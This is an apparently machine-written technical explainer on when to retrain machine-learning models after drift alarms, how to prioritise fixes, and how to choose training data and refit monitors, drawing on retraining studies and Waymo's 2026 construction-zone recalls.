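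Whether the cars' requests were false alarms depends on what they were meant to detect. If they were meant to detect that a car was about to make a mistake, many were probably false alarms, since the cars were already designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's remedy was to make them request help less often. The cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but this does not prove that the requests were unnecessary, because some cars may have crossed only after a person confirmed the choice. Police were also directing traffic at some junctions, where the four-way-stop rule could have been wrong. To settle the question, engineers would need to know how often an assistant's answer changed what the car did.

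If the condition to be detected is a departure from what the designers had planned for, the requests were true alarms. Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to its current scale. The assumption about how many cars would need help at once was wrong. Koopman similarly told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

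Dispatchers had already made five calls to the hotline, totalling 38 minutes, during another emergency in the city on 8 June 2025, without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA. Anyone who had investigated why those calls failed might have found the shortage of capacity six months before the blackout.

A Waymo representative told ABC7 News that the company can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars no longer need to request help at dark signals (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This replaces hundreds of requests with one message, but it also removes the requests that revealed the problem. The cars could still log each moment when they would have requested help, without stopping or waiting for a reply. Engineers could then see where the next outage begins and check whether the cars made mistakes at any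 of the logged junctions.

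## Deciding whether and when to retrain

A drift alarm shows at most that something has changed. Retraining helps only if the change has made the model worse and a new model would do better, yet many teams retrain whenever an alarm goes off.

A shift in the data may matter little. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, took a public set of 590,000 transactions collected for fraud-detection research, split it at the midpoint, and found that 190 of the 428 features had shifted. At the significance level used, chance alone would produce less than one. Yet the fraud model did not consistently lose accuracy, so retraining it because of those shifts would probably have been a waste.

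Retraining can also do damage. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* that if the alarm comes from a broken data feed, the new model learns the fault. Even when the change is genuine, few examples of the new conditions are available at first. In their experiments, labels arrive 800 inputs late and their method retrains only once 70% of a 2,700-input training window is labelled, so it cannot retrain until about 2,690 inputs after the change.

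### Comparing a retrain with a stale model

In March 2026, Katz, in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, proposed a simple rule for the decision. Let p be the probability that a real, harmful shift has happened, R the cost of retraining, and B the cost of staying with a stale model until somebody replaces it. If retraining fully repairs the model, the costs are:

| | No real shift | Real shift |
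|---|---|---|
| Retrain | R | R |
| Keep the model | 0 | B |

Retraining costs R either way, and keeping the model costs p × B on average. Retraining is therefore cheaper when p × B > R, or

p > R / B

A follow-up, *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026), writes the threshold as churn / (churn + wait). The two thresholds are equal if churn is R and wait is B − R, the extra loss from not retraining after a real shift.

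In one of Katz's examples, a retrain costs about $1,000, including engineers' time and the risk of deploying a worse model, and a stale model costs $500 a day. If a shift is certain, retraining is worth its cost if the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days. If the next scheduled retrain is 20 days away, the loss avoided by retraining now, B, is $10,000, and the team should retrain now if the probability of a shift, p, is above 10%.

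An alarm changes p. Say that harmful shifts begin in 2% of weeks, and that the monitor raises an alarm in 80% of those weeks and in 10% of all others. The alarm multiplies the odds of a harmful shift by 80/10:

odds after the alarm = (0.02 / 0.98) × 8 = 0.163

That is a probability of 14%, just enough to justify a retrain. A week without an alarm lowers the probability to about 0.5%.

A monitor that reacts to anything unfamiliar might also raise an alarm in 60% of the weeks without a harmful shift. An alarm would then increase the probability of a harmful shift only from 2% to 2.6%, far below the threshold, so engineers should not connect the monitor directly to the retraining pipeline.

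The starting probability matters too. If it is 5%, the same alarm from the better monitor would raise the probability to 30%. Katz suggests using a higher starting probability around product launches, price changes and other known disruptions, and requiring stronger evidence in quiet periods.

Katz also recommends varying the cost estimates by a factor of two. If a retrain really costs $2,000, the threshold in the example rises to 20%, and a 14% probability no longer justifies retraining. The decision is therefore sensitive to the cost of a retrain, which most teams would have to guess.

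Often there is a better choice than either retraining or waiting. Suppose $100 pays for labelling enough recent inputs to settle whether the shift is harmful, and that this takes a day. The average costs after the alarm are:

| Response | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Keep the model | $1,404 |
| Retrain immediately | $1,000 |
| Check first, and retrain only if the shift is harmful | $310 |

Checking each alarm before deciding whether to retrain costs an average of $310: $100 for the check, $140 for the 14% chance of needing a retrain, and $70 for the chance of a day's extra errors. This is much cheaper than retraining after every alarm because six out of seven alarms do not call for a retrain.

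Another check is to fit a small "shadow" model to recent data and compare it with the deployed one. If the shadow model does clearly better, retraining will probably help. If both do badly, Katz advises looking for a problem in the features, the labels or the data pipeline.

### Counting costs over a longer period

The inequality treats each decision on its own, although a retrain today makes another one next month less useful. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add up the costs over a fixed number of periods, T:

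total cost = c × number of retrains + e × N × sum of the error rates in all periods

Here c is the cost of a retrain, e is the cost of an error, and N is the number of predictions in each period. Dividing everything by e × N leaves a single cost ratio, α = c / (e × N):

scaled cost = α × number of retrains + sum of the error rates

If α is 0.1, one retrain costs as much as an extra ten errors per hundred predictions for one period.

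Take a model whose error rate is 10% when new and rises by 2 percentage points each period. At the start of an eight-period horizon it is already one period old. With the best possible timing, the scaled costs are:

| Retrains | Sum of error rates | Cost if α = 0.1 | Cost if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.52 | 1.52 | **1.52** |
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 0.98 | **1.18** | 1.98 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 1.22 | 2.42 |

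Two retrains are best when α is 0.1, and none when it is 0.5.

Regol and colleagues also give an upper bound on the best number of retrains, r*:

r* ≤ T − √(α / L)

L is the largest difference in error rate, on the same data, between models trained in consecutive periods. After r retrains, another retrain can produce a model at most T − r periods newer than the current one, and the team can use it for at most about T − r periods. Retraining again therefore saves at most about L × (T − r)², so it can be worthwhile only if that amount exceeds α.

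In the example L is 0.02. The bound rules out retraining altogether once α is above 0.98, although never retraining is already the cheapest option above 0.40. On one of the synthetic datasets that Regol and colleagues tested, the corresponding values were 0.96 and about 0.5. The bound is therefore a quick test for whether retraining is worth considering, but a poor way to choose how often to do it. (It also fails when retraining is almost free. In that case the best plan in the example is to retrain in all eight periods, but the formula gives fewer than eight.)

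To choose when to retrain, Regol and colleagues forecast future error rates with a method they call UPF:

1. Test each past model on each later batch of data and record its error rate.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts the error rate from when the model was trained, when it is used, the gap between the two, and how far the average inputs have recently moved.
3. Use the regression to forecast a range of error rates for the current model and for models that do not exist yet.
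4. Estimate the range of total costs for retraining now and for keeping the model, and choose the option with the lower 95th percentile.

The regression needs little data. In the experiments it started from 21 recorded error rates.

The researchers compared UPF with an earlier cost-aware method called CARA and with several drift detectors. One detector, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent values and raises an alarm when two parts of the window differ by more than chance would explain. On data about electricity prices, the average results were:

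| Method | Retrains (α = 0.1) | Cost (α = 0.1) | Retrains (α = 0.9) | Cost (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |
| UPF | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| CARA | 0.3 | 2.73 | 0 | 2.78 |
| ADWIN | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |

ADWIN takes no account of cost, so it retrained once on average whether retraining was cheap or expensive.

Over a range of values of α, UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA had a slightly lower cost on the seventh, flight delays. UPF's cost was 18% below the next best method's on wildlife photographs, where the researchers ran only three trials, but less than 0.1% below on a set of hotel and restaurant reviews.

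UPF did less well in an independent test by Kwak, Jung and Park (2026), *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, which adapted it to eight forecasting datasets and three types of model. Its average rank was worse than a fixed schedule's for all three types. Kwak and colleagues were promoting their own method and measured accuracy, not total cost, but their results suggest that UPF's advantage may not carry over to other tasks.

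### Fixed schedules against alarms

Dasari's study, from August 2026, is the broadest comparison of schedules and alarms, with 3,933 simulated runs. They used artificial data, network traffic containing attacks, and loan records. Each stream allowed 5, 10 or 20 retrains, and a new model went live only after a delay. Dasari compared four policies:

- retrain at fixed intervals
- retrain when the error rate over recent inputs passes a threshold
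- retrain when ADWIN detects a change in the errors
- never retrain

The change began halfway through each stream. In an abrupt change, the relation between inputs and correct outputs switched at once. In a gradual change it moved over 1,000 inputs, and in a recurring change it switched back and forth every 1,000 inputs. For models frozen between retrains, the accuracy after the change on artificial data was:

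| Policy | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining on a schedule clearly beat retraining after either kind of alarm when change was abrupt or gradual. Alarms did better only when old conditions kept returning, and the error threshold's 4-point lead there could be due to chance (p = 0.14 after correction for multiple tests). On the loan data, the schedule did better in all three cases.

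Dasari also ran the policies on models that learned a little from every new input. The choice of policy hardly mattered for these models on artificial data, where all four policies gave an accuracy of about 77%, even with very long delays. On the loan data, full retraining was, if anything, slightly harmful. Retraining on a schedule gave 70.2% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for never retraining. Each full retrain used only a small batch of recent records, so the model briefly lost some of what it had learned earlier.

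### Why the alarms did badly

With short delays, the error-threshold policy used all its retrains on false alarms before the change and had none left afterwards. On artificial data, the normal error rate was about 23.8%, and Dasari set the threshold at 27% for the error rate averaged over 200 inputs. That average varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so the threshold was only about one standard deviation above normal and false alarms were bound to be common.

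ADWIN, by contrast, used too little of its budget under gradual change, only 30% even with frozen models. It detects change from a clear difference between older and newer errors, which gradual change may never produce.

On the fraud data, however, ADWIN raised far too many alarms. Only 3.5% of the transactions were fraudulent, which made the errors very erratic. In 51 of 54 trial settings, ADWIN used up its budget on false alarms before the point where Dasari was looking for a change.

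No retrain can start while another is in progress, so a schedule misses retrains if its interval is shorter than the delay before a new model goes live. For example, a schedule of one retrain every 500 inputs, with a delay of 520 inputs, misses every second slot and completes about 10 retrains instead of 20. Engineers can avoid this by making the interval longer than the delay.

Oddly, the error threshold's accuracy after an abrupt change was higher with a long delay (71.7%) than with a short one (49.3%), because the long delay stopped it from using up all its retrains early. A deliberate waiting period between retrains might have had the same effect. The low scores therefore reflect a badly set threshold with no waiting period as much as they reflect retraining on alarms in general.

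### How far the result extends

Other studies have found well-designed triggers that beat schedules. In the simulations in Katz's follow-up, a trigger tuned to the cost of retraining beat a tuned schedule in all 72 settings with a shift, and its total cost was about a third lower on average. But Katz used artificial data and a simple model, and could compare that model with an ideal, continuously updated version, which few production systems have.

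Kwak and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from recent errors, when a forecasting model was about to get worse. Retraining based on its predictions beat the same number of evenly spaced retrains on seven of eight datasets. About 71% of these retrains came while the original model was getting worse, compared with 48% for a fixed schedule and 52% for the drift detector ADWIN.

The cost of a retrain matters as well. Sadeghian and colleagues tested six policies on 13 streams with delayed labels, and ranked them by correct predictions minus the cost of their actions. These are three of the average ranks, where 1 is best:

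| Cost of a retrain | Fixed schedule | ADWIN alarm | Never retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 error | 1.77 | 2.15 | 4.46 |
| 100 errors | 2.92 | 2.69 | 3.77 |
| 200 errors | 4.00 | 3.15 | 3.54 |

Frequent scheduled retraining did best when it was nearly free and worst of these three when it was expensive.

Recalibration takes less work than retraining and may also be enough. It adjusts a model's predicted probabilities without changing how it ranks cases. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) studied a model that predicted defaults on 1.35 million loans. Over nine years, a policy based on drift and performance thresholds needed one retrain and two recalibrations. Its AUROC was 0.641, compared with 0.661 for retraining every year and 0.608 for never updating the model. However, Rahman and Tabassum chose the drift thresholds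 using the same nine years, so a team that had to set them in advance would probably do a little worse.

Dasari's study tested only linear models, and a large neural network may respond differently to small updates. Labels also arrived immediately after each prediction, which is unrealistic for a loan that may default years later or a runway camera in flight. Updating after every input requires immediate labels, and in an aircraft it would also mean flying with a model that nobody had tested in its current form.

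The choice of data favoured retraining. Dasari rejected three of five real datasets, including the fraud data, mostly because they had no usable shift that made a model worse. This was reasonable for comparing retraining policies, but it left out cases where the right response to a shift is to do nothing.

Both kinds of alarm relied on observed errors, so the study does not show whether alarms about unfamiliar inputs, which need no labels, help time retrains. Such alarms can come early, as in the fog tests on the runway camera, but they can also come when no retrain is needed.

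There is only a little direct evidence on how retraining in response to a monitor compares with retraining on a schedule. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) grouped successive batches of malware samples by similarity and retrained the classifiers only when the quality of the grouping changed. Accuracy was about the same as with retraining at every interval. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which a monitor-driven policy did not beat periodic retraining in the main comparison. On streams with no drift, though, the monitor never triggered retraining, while the schedule triggered it three times.

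### What a schedule leaves out

Scheduled retraining works best when engineers know roughly how fast conditions change. *Modyn* (2023), which describes a system for managing retraining, notes that the researchers set time-based triggers from their experience of when drift occurs. Engineers have no such experience of conditions they did not anticipate.

A schedule also gives no help in choosing what data to collect. Take the fleet in which one landing in 1,000 is in a condition new to its designers. Suppose the team can afford to label about 600 of a month's 30,000 landings before the next scheduled retrain:

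- If it picks them at random, it can expect fewer than one landing in the new condition.
- If it uses the landings flagged by the monitor with the loose threshold, it gets about 27.

Only the second dataset gives the model much chance to learn the new condition, though retraining may happen on the same day and cost the same with either one. The team should still add ordinary landings, because a model trained mainly on flagged ones could get worse at everything else.

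For the same reason, retraining immediately after an alarm can be too early. If snow has just appeared beside one runway, a model retrained that evening will have only a handful of snowy images to learn from. A more useful first response is to save and label images of snow, and perhaps request more from other airports. Engineers can then retrain the model once they have enough images for training and a separate set for testing.

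A team can keep a schedule for slow, familiar change and use alarms to decide what to add to the next training set. Dasari suggests studying a related approach, in which alarms trigger extra retrains on top of a regular schedule. A team can use the inequality to help decide when an extra retrain is worthwhile. If R is $1,000 and B is $500 a day, a team that is 50% sure of a harmful shift and already has the data should retrain early when the next scheduled date is more than four days away.

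## Deciding what to fix first

A team that investigates its alarms will usually confirm more problems than it can fix at once. If it ranks them by how many alarms each one caused, it will work on common conditions first and may leave dangerous ones for later.

### Estimating priority

A better ranking starts from the harm each condition does. The formula here is our own illustration:

expected harm = share of operation affected × added error × harm per error

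Bensalem and colleagues provide a basis for multiplying share by error. They define a network's error as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong, so a mistake on a common input counts for more than one on a rare input. But that definition counts a needless stop the same as a collision with a road worker, so the formula also needs a factor for harm.

Take an imaginary fleet of driverless cars that has trouble with wet leaves and with closed freeway lanes. Added error is the increase in the share of hours in which a car makes a mistake, and all the figures are invented:

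| | A: wet leaves | B: closed freeway lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hours | 2% | 0.05% |
| Added error | 1 percentage point | 40 percentage points |
| Harm per error | 1 | 50 |
| Extra errors per million hours | 200 | 200 |
| Expected harm per million hours | 200 | 10,000 |

Wet leaves cause 40 times as many alarms as closed lanes if the monitor is equally sensitive to both, but closed lanes do 50 times as much harm. The two conditions cause the same number of extra errors, so the difference in harm comes entirely from the harm per error. No monitor measures this, so engineers have to estimate it from crash records, simulations and judgement. A rough estimate can be enough to rank the conditions. If engineers have overstated the harm of an error in a closed lane fivefold, closed lanes still do ten times as much harm as wet leaves.

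Random audits give a fairer estimate of the share of hours affected than alarm counts do.

### Adding cost and delay

Suppose the fleet drives 100,000 hours a month, and that each fix would remove all the added error once it is ready. This is what the fixes would achieve in the first year:

| | A: wet leaves | B: closed freeway lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per month | 20 | 1,000 |
| Time until the fix is ready | 1 month | 6 months |
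| Harm prevented in the first year | 220 | 6,000 |
| Cost of the fix | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Harm prevented per $1,000 | 22 | 30 |

The lead of closed lanes shrinks from a factor of 50 to 1.4. If their fix took eight months, wet leaves would come first.

It would still be wrong to let the cars keep driving into closed lanes for eight months. The calculation helps a team divide its engineering budget, but a condition that does this much harm also needs a temporary measure that takes effect within days.

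### When the figures are uncertain

The first few cases of a new condition are too few to estimate the network's error rate well. If the network is wrong in two of five cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 5% to 85%. The team may do better to learn more before fixing anything.

Suppose a team can fix only one problem this month. Condition C does 300 units of harm a month. Condition D has a 20% chance of doing 1,000 and an 80% chance of doing none, so it does 200 on average, and the team would fix C. If the team investigated D first and learned which was true, there is a 20% chance that it would fix D instead and prevent 700 more units a month. The information is worth 140 units a month on average, minus the resources the investigation uses and the harm done while it lasts.

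Labelling a few cases can often settle such a question. If D causes errors in 40% of cases, the chance that ten labelled cases would all be correct is only 0.6%. A more precise figure for wet leaves would be much less useful, because their harm would have to be 15 times the current estimate to match C.

### Alternatives to retraining

The cause of an error determines whether retraining can remove it. Bensalem and colleagues split a network's error into three parts:

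- Estimation error is the gap between the trained network and the best network with the same architecture. Better training can reduce it.
- Approximation error is the gap between that best network and the best possible classifier. Reducing it takes a different architecture.
- Bayes error remains even for the best possible classifier, for example because two people would label the same image differently. Training cannot reduce it, but better data collection can.

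Engineers can't measure these parts exactly, but they can look for signs of each. If people who see only the camera image can't tell whether a lane is closed, more images from the same camera are unlikely to help, but a second sensor or a map of planned roadworks might.

| Response | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow the operational design domain (ODD) | Errors do severe harm and the system can avoid the condition | Users lose part of the service |
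| Add a rule | Engineers can describe the condition and the system can detect it | The rule may cause trouble in situations nobody considered |
| Change a sensor | The inputs lack the necessary information | Slow and expensive, and the model may need retraining on the new inputs |
| Collect data first | The team has too few examples | The harm continues unless the team also restricts operation |
| Retrain | The team has enough varied and correctly labelled examples | The model may get worse elsewhere |

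These responses work well in sequence. A team can narrow the ODD at once, collect data, retrain, and widen the ODD again after testing. A restriction also puts pressure on the team to finish quickly. If keeping the imaginary fleet off freeways costs $300,000 a month in lost fares, each month of delay costs more than the fix, and managers will be tempted to lift the restriction early.

### Waymo's freeway construction zones

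In its recalls over construction zones, Waymo restricted its cars before repairing them, and the problem then recurred. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, gives the company's account of the first recall. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, and Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, give details of the November recall.

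| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviews the events and restricts freeway driving until operational changes are in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | The committee meets and restricts freeway driving while engineers look for the causes |
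| 8 June | The company's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed freeway lanes in eight more events, and Waymo updates the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes that cones mark as closed |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
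| 19 November | Waymo files a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, with no finished remedy |

Waymo does not say in the June filing how it learned of the April and May events, so the source could have been a monitor, a passenger or the police. The committee's first recorded meeting came nine days after the first event and one day after five more. Staff may have examined the first event sooner, but a team that ranks by expected harm would not wait for a cluster of events before examining a car that has driven into a construction zone.

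Waymo is more specific about one event in an earlier filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In September 2025, a car slowed for a school bus and then moved off before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event "through field monitoring".

The April restriction did not prevent the May events. According to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, it applied to Phoenix. If so, it covered the place where the problem had appeared, but the underlying weakness was not specific to Phoenix. The robotaxis also entered the construction zones differently in May, through gaps between cones instead of past signs on a ramp.

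Waymo gives two possible causes for the May events. The cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. More training images of cones might help with recognition, but they would not change a car's priorities. The first version of the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms. By 2 July Waymo had listed several changes:

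- better recognition of construction zones
- higher priority for construction zones over other hazards
- lower speed when a car detects that it may be in one
- a better response to emergency vehicles there
- better identification of planned closures, and more help from remote staff

The lower speed is a useful kind of rule because it applies even when the car is unsure.

In November the order was different. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that, according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), corrective actions and restrictions were already in place. But Waymo's cars were still using freeways when it updated the software on 6 November, and three of them entered closed lanes three days later. The DMV cited three cars entering a closure on Route 101, which *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*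 (Associated Press, 2026) dates to 5 November. It is unclear whether these are the three cars that Waymo dates to 9 November.

The DMV also cited a car that tried to pass police during a traffic break, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, expects companies to solve such situations one at a time, "recall by recall". A rule against overtaking any police car that is blocking the road would cover more of these situations than training on traffic breaks alone.

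Waymo then also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. This was the second such halt of the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's restriction will stay until the company corrects the problems.

### Recall dates and repair dates

A recall date doesn't show when a company limited a danger or repaired its cause. Waymo filed a second recall on 19 November, after a car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, lost sight of the officer and had a collision. It had finished the software update for that recall on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

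Waymo's first response to flooded roads was to limit the danger. On 20 April an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road, and the company made operational changes the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo reported the recall on 1 May. The report describes the fault as software that may let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. Since the car slows, the fault may lie more in its response than in its perception, so a rule about when to stop could help more than extra pictures of floods.

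A problem should stay in the queue until evidence from operation shows that the fix works. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is investigating whether Waymo's update for handling school buses failed, because most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed it.

The June filing lists 13 construction-zone events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the November recall lists 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The similar counts don't mean that the June fix achieved little, because the fleet had grown and freeway driving was restricted for part of the spring. Without the number of freeway miles, or better still the number of closures the cars met, outsiders can't tell whether the rate fell.

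Cars in the imaginary fleet spend 50 hours a month around closed lanes. The team could aim for six weeks without an error there, which by the rule of three would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 4% per hour. But the cars don't drive around those closed lanes while they are kept off freeways, so the team has to test the fix on closed tracks, in simulation or with safety drivers, and then lift the restriction in stages.

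### Choosing training data from flagged inputs

When retraining is the right fix, flagged inputs are the obvious source of rare examples. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar approach in robotics, in which the Sirius family of systems retrains a robot's control model on data from human interventions.

Taking the strangest inputs first would be a mistake, since hundreds of them may be neighbouring frames from one event or images from one broken camera. A team could choose the data as follows:

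1. Remove inputs that came from faulty sensors or software, and keep them for testing the monitor.
2. Group the rest by condition, and divide the labelling budget according to each condition's expected harm.
3. Within each condition, take one or two inputs per event, from as many places, days and vehicles as possible.
4. Add similar inputs that need a different answer, such as open lanes with cones beside them.
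5. Add a random sample of ordinary operation, which also picks up some of what the monitor misses.
6. Keep whole events and places aside for testing, so that near-copies of a training image do not end up in the test set.

The team can check whether selecting flagged inputs for training is worth the effort by training a second model on the same number of randomly chosen inputs. It should compare both models on the new condition and on a random sample of inputs from operation, because a test on flagged inputs alone would favour the model trained on them.

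### A distorted training mix

Adding flagged inputs to the training set makes rare conditions look common. Suppose lanes are closed in 0.05% of real scenes but in 10% of the training scenes. A classifier that has learned the training mix perfectly will overstate the odds of a closed lane in real scenes by a factor of about 222. If the true probability is 1%, the classifier will estimate 69%, and the car may brake hard on an open freeway.

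Engineers could restore the real mix by giving each closed-lane scene a tiny weight in training, but this would remove most of the benefit of collecting those scenes. As a compromise, they could weight scenes by harm. If closed lanes appear in 0.05% of real scenes and an error in one does 50 times as much harm as an ordinary error, closed-lane scenes should carry about 2.4% of the total weight, or 2.5 parts for every 100 parts given to ordinary scenes. In a training set where they make up 10% of the scenes, each would then count about a quarter as much as an ordinary scene. The classifier will still overstate the odds of a closed lane by a factor of 50, but that factor will match the extra harm. Engineers can also correct the probabilities after training and account for the extra harm in the software that decides how to drive.

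### Losing old skills

Retraining can make a system lose old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, but any update can have this effect. Waymo's school-bus recall applied only to software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, so an update may have introduced the fault, though not necessarily through retraining.

Retraining to fix one condition can do more harm than good if it makes the system even slightly less accurate elsewhere. Suppose it removes all the added error in one condition but raises the error rate by 0.1 percentage points everywhere else, and each extra error causes 1 unit of harm. Over 100,000 hours, that adds about 100 errors, or 100 units of harm. The fix for closed lanes is still worthwhile because it prevents 1,000 units of harm, but the fix for wet leaves prevents only 20 and would leave the fleet worse off.

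Such a small loss is hard to detect. If the normal error rate is 2%, engineers would need about 300,000 labelled inputs per model for an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 2.1%. They would need fewer if they ran both models on the same inputs and compared only the cases where exactly one is wrong. They should also report results separately for conditions where errors do great harm, because a large loss in one of these may barely change the average.

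### Attackers who want to be flagged

An attacker can easily get data into the training set of a pipeline that trains on unusual inputs. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, 100 of them from an attacker, and the team labels 600 for training. If the team chooses those 600 at random, an average of 0.06 inputs will come from the attacker. If it takes the 600 strangest, and the attacker has made all 100 strange enough to be chosen, the attacker's inputs make up 17% of the new data.

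Human labelling limits the damage because reviewers can label misleading images correctly. The attacker can still use up the labelling budget and distort the mix of labelled images. The risk is greater when labels come from users' ratings or other signals that the attacker controls.

A team can limit how many inputs it accepts from any one user, place or day, and record where each one came from. It can also train the model with and without a suspicious group of inputs and compare the results. But a genuine new condition may appear suddenly in one place, and a strict limit could exclude the examples the team most needs, so reviewers should look at a group before rejecting it.

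### Monitors that keep learning

Retraining the network changes its internal features, so a monitor that reads them needs refitting. A monitor that reads only the images will still run, but its reference data will be out of date. If the training set now includes snow, an alarm about snow no longer indicates a gap in the training data. Engineers should run stored inputs through the new network, refit the monitor and set its thresholds again. For a while they should also run the old monitor on the old network, so that they don't mistake a drop in alarms caused by refitting for a change in the environment.

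In a November 2026 study, Jadhav and colleagues tested a monitor without refitting it, using recordings of real robot arms whose task and control model both changed without warning. They used AUROC to measure how well the monitor's peak scores separated failing from successful attempts at the same task. It fell from 0.62 to 0.536, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A new threshold could not have helped, because it does not change the order of the scores.

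Their own monitor, SFF, keeps learning in operation:

1. Before deployment, a small network learns to predict failure from the control model's internal features. All its layers except the last then stay fixed.
2. During an attempt, the monitor raises an alarm if its highest score so far exceeds the threshold.
3. Afterwards, it refits the last layer to the outcomes so far, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The refit can give older attempts less weight, and a penalty keeps the layer close to its original version while outcomes are few.
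4. If the attempt succeeded, the monitor also adjusts the threshold.

A false alarm, meaning an alarm during an attempt that succeeds, raises the threshold by 0.045. A success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes cancel out when one success in ten sets off an alarm, which is the target rate. After N successes, the overall false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be within 21/N of that target, or about 2 percentage points after 1,000 successes. The guarantee does not cover the false-alarm rate in each condition or the share of failures that the monitor catches.

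The researchers compared SFF with a frozen monitor and with one that refits on recent attempts whenever a drift test raises an alarm:

| Test | Frozen | Refit after a drift alarm | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: ten long tasks | 0.707 | 0.656 | 0.736 |
| Simulation: ten goals in one kitchen | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.748 |
| Simulation: seven kinds of disturbance | 0.781 | 0.759 | 0.802 |
| Simulation: earlier tasks, new random settings | 0.719 | 0.671 | 0.752 |
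| Simulation: earlier tasks, different control model | 0.663 | 0.632 | 0.656 |
| Recordings of real robots | 0.536 | 0.543 | 0.656 |

In every simulation, refitting the monitor after a drift alarm did worse than leaving it alone, probably because refitting discarded useful older data. On the real recordings, a full refit at the exact moment of the change did help, with a score of 0.613, perhaps because the old features no longer applied.

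SFF improves results only modestly. On the ten long tasks, which the researchers had chosen as their main test, the 95% range for the improvement just reaches zero. In the kitchen test, a simple novelty score that needs no outcomes did better, at 0.805. On the real robots, SFF ranked a failing attempt above a successful one only about two times in three. The researchers also replayed recordings for this test, so no alarm stopped a robot.

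The method also assumes that somebody records the correct outcome of every attempt. But a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything might be recorded as a success, and the monitor would gradually learn to treat closed lanes as safe.

Even when a learning monitor is trained on correct outcomes, its scores are a poor record of the environment, because the same input can score high in March and low in June. Engineers who use a learning monitor as a guard should also run a frozen novelty monitor, and refit it only when they retrain the model.
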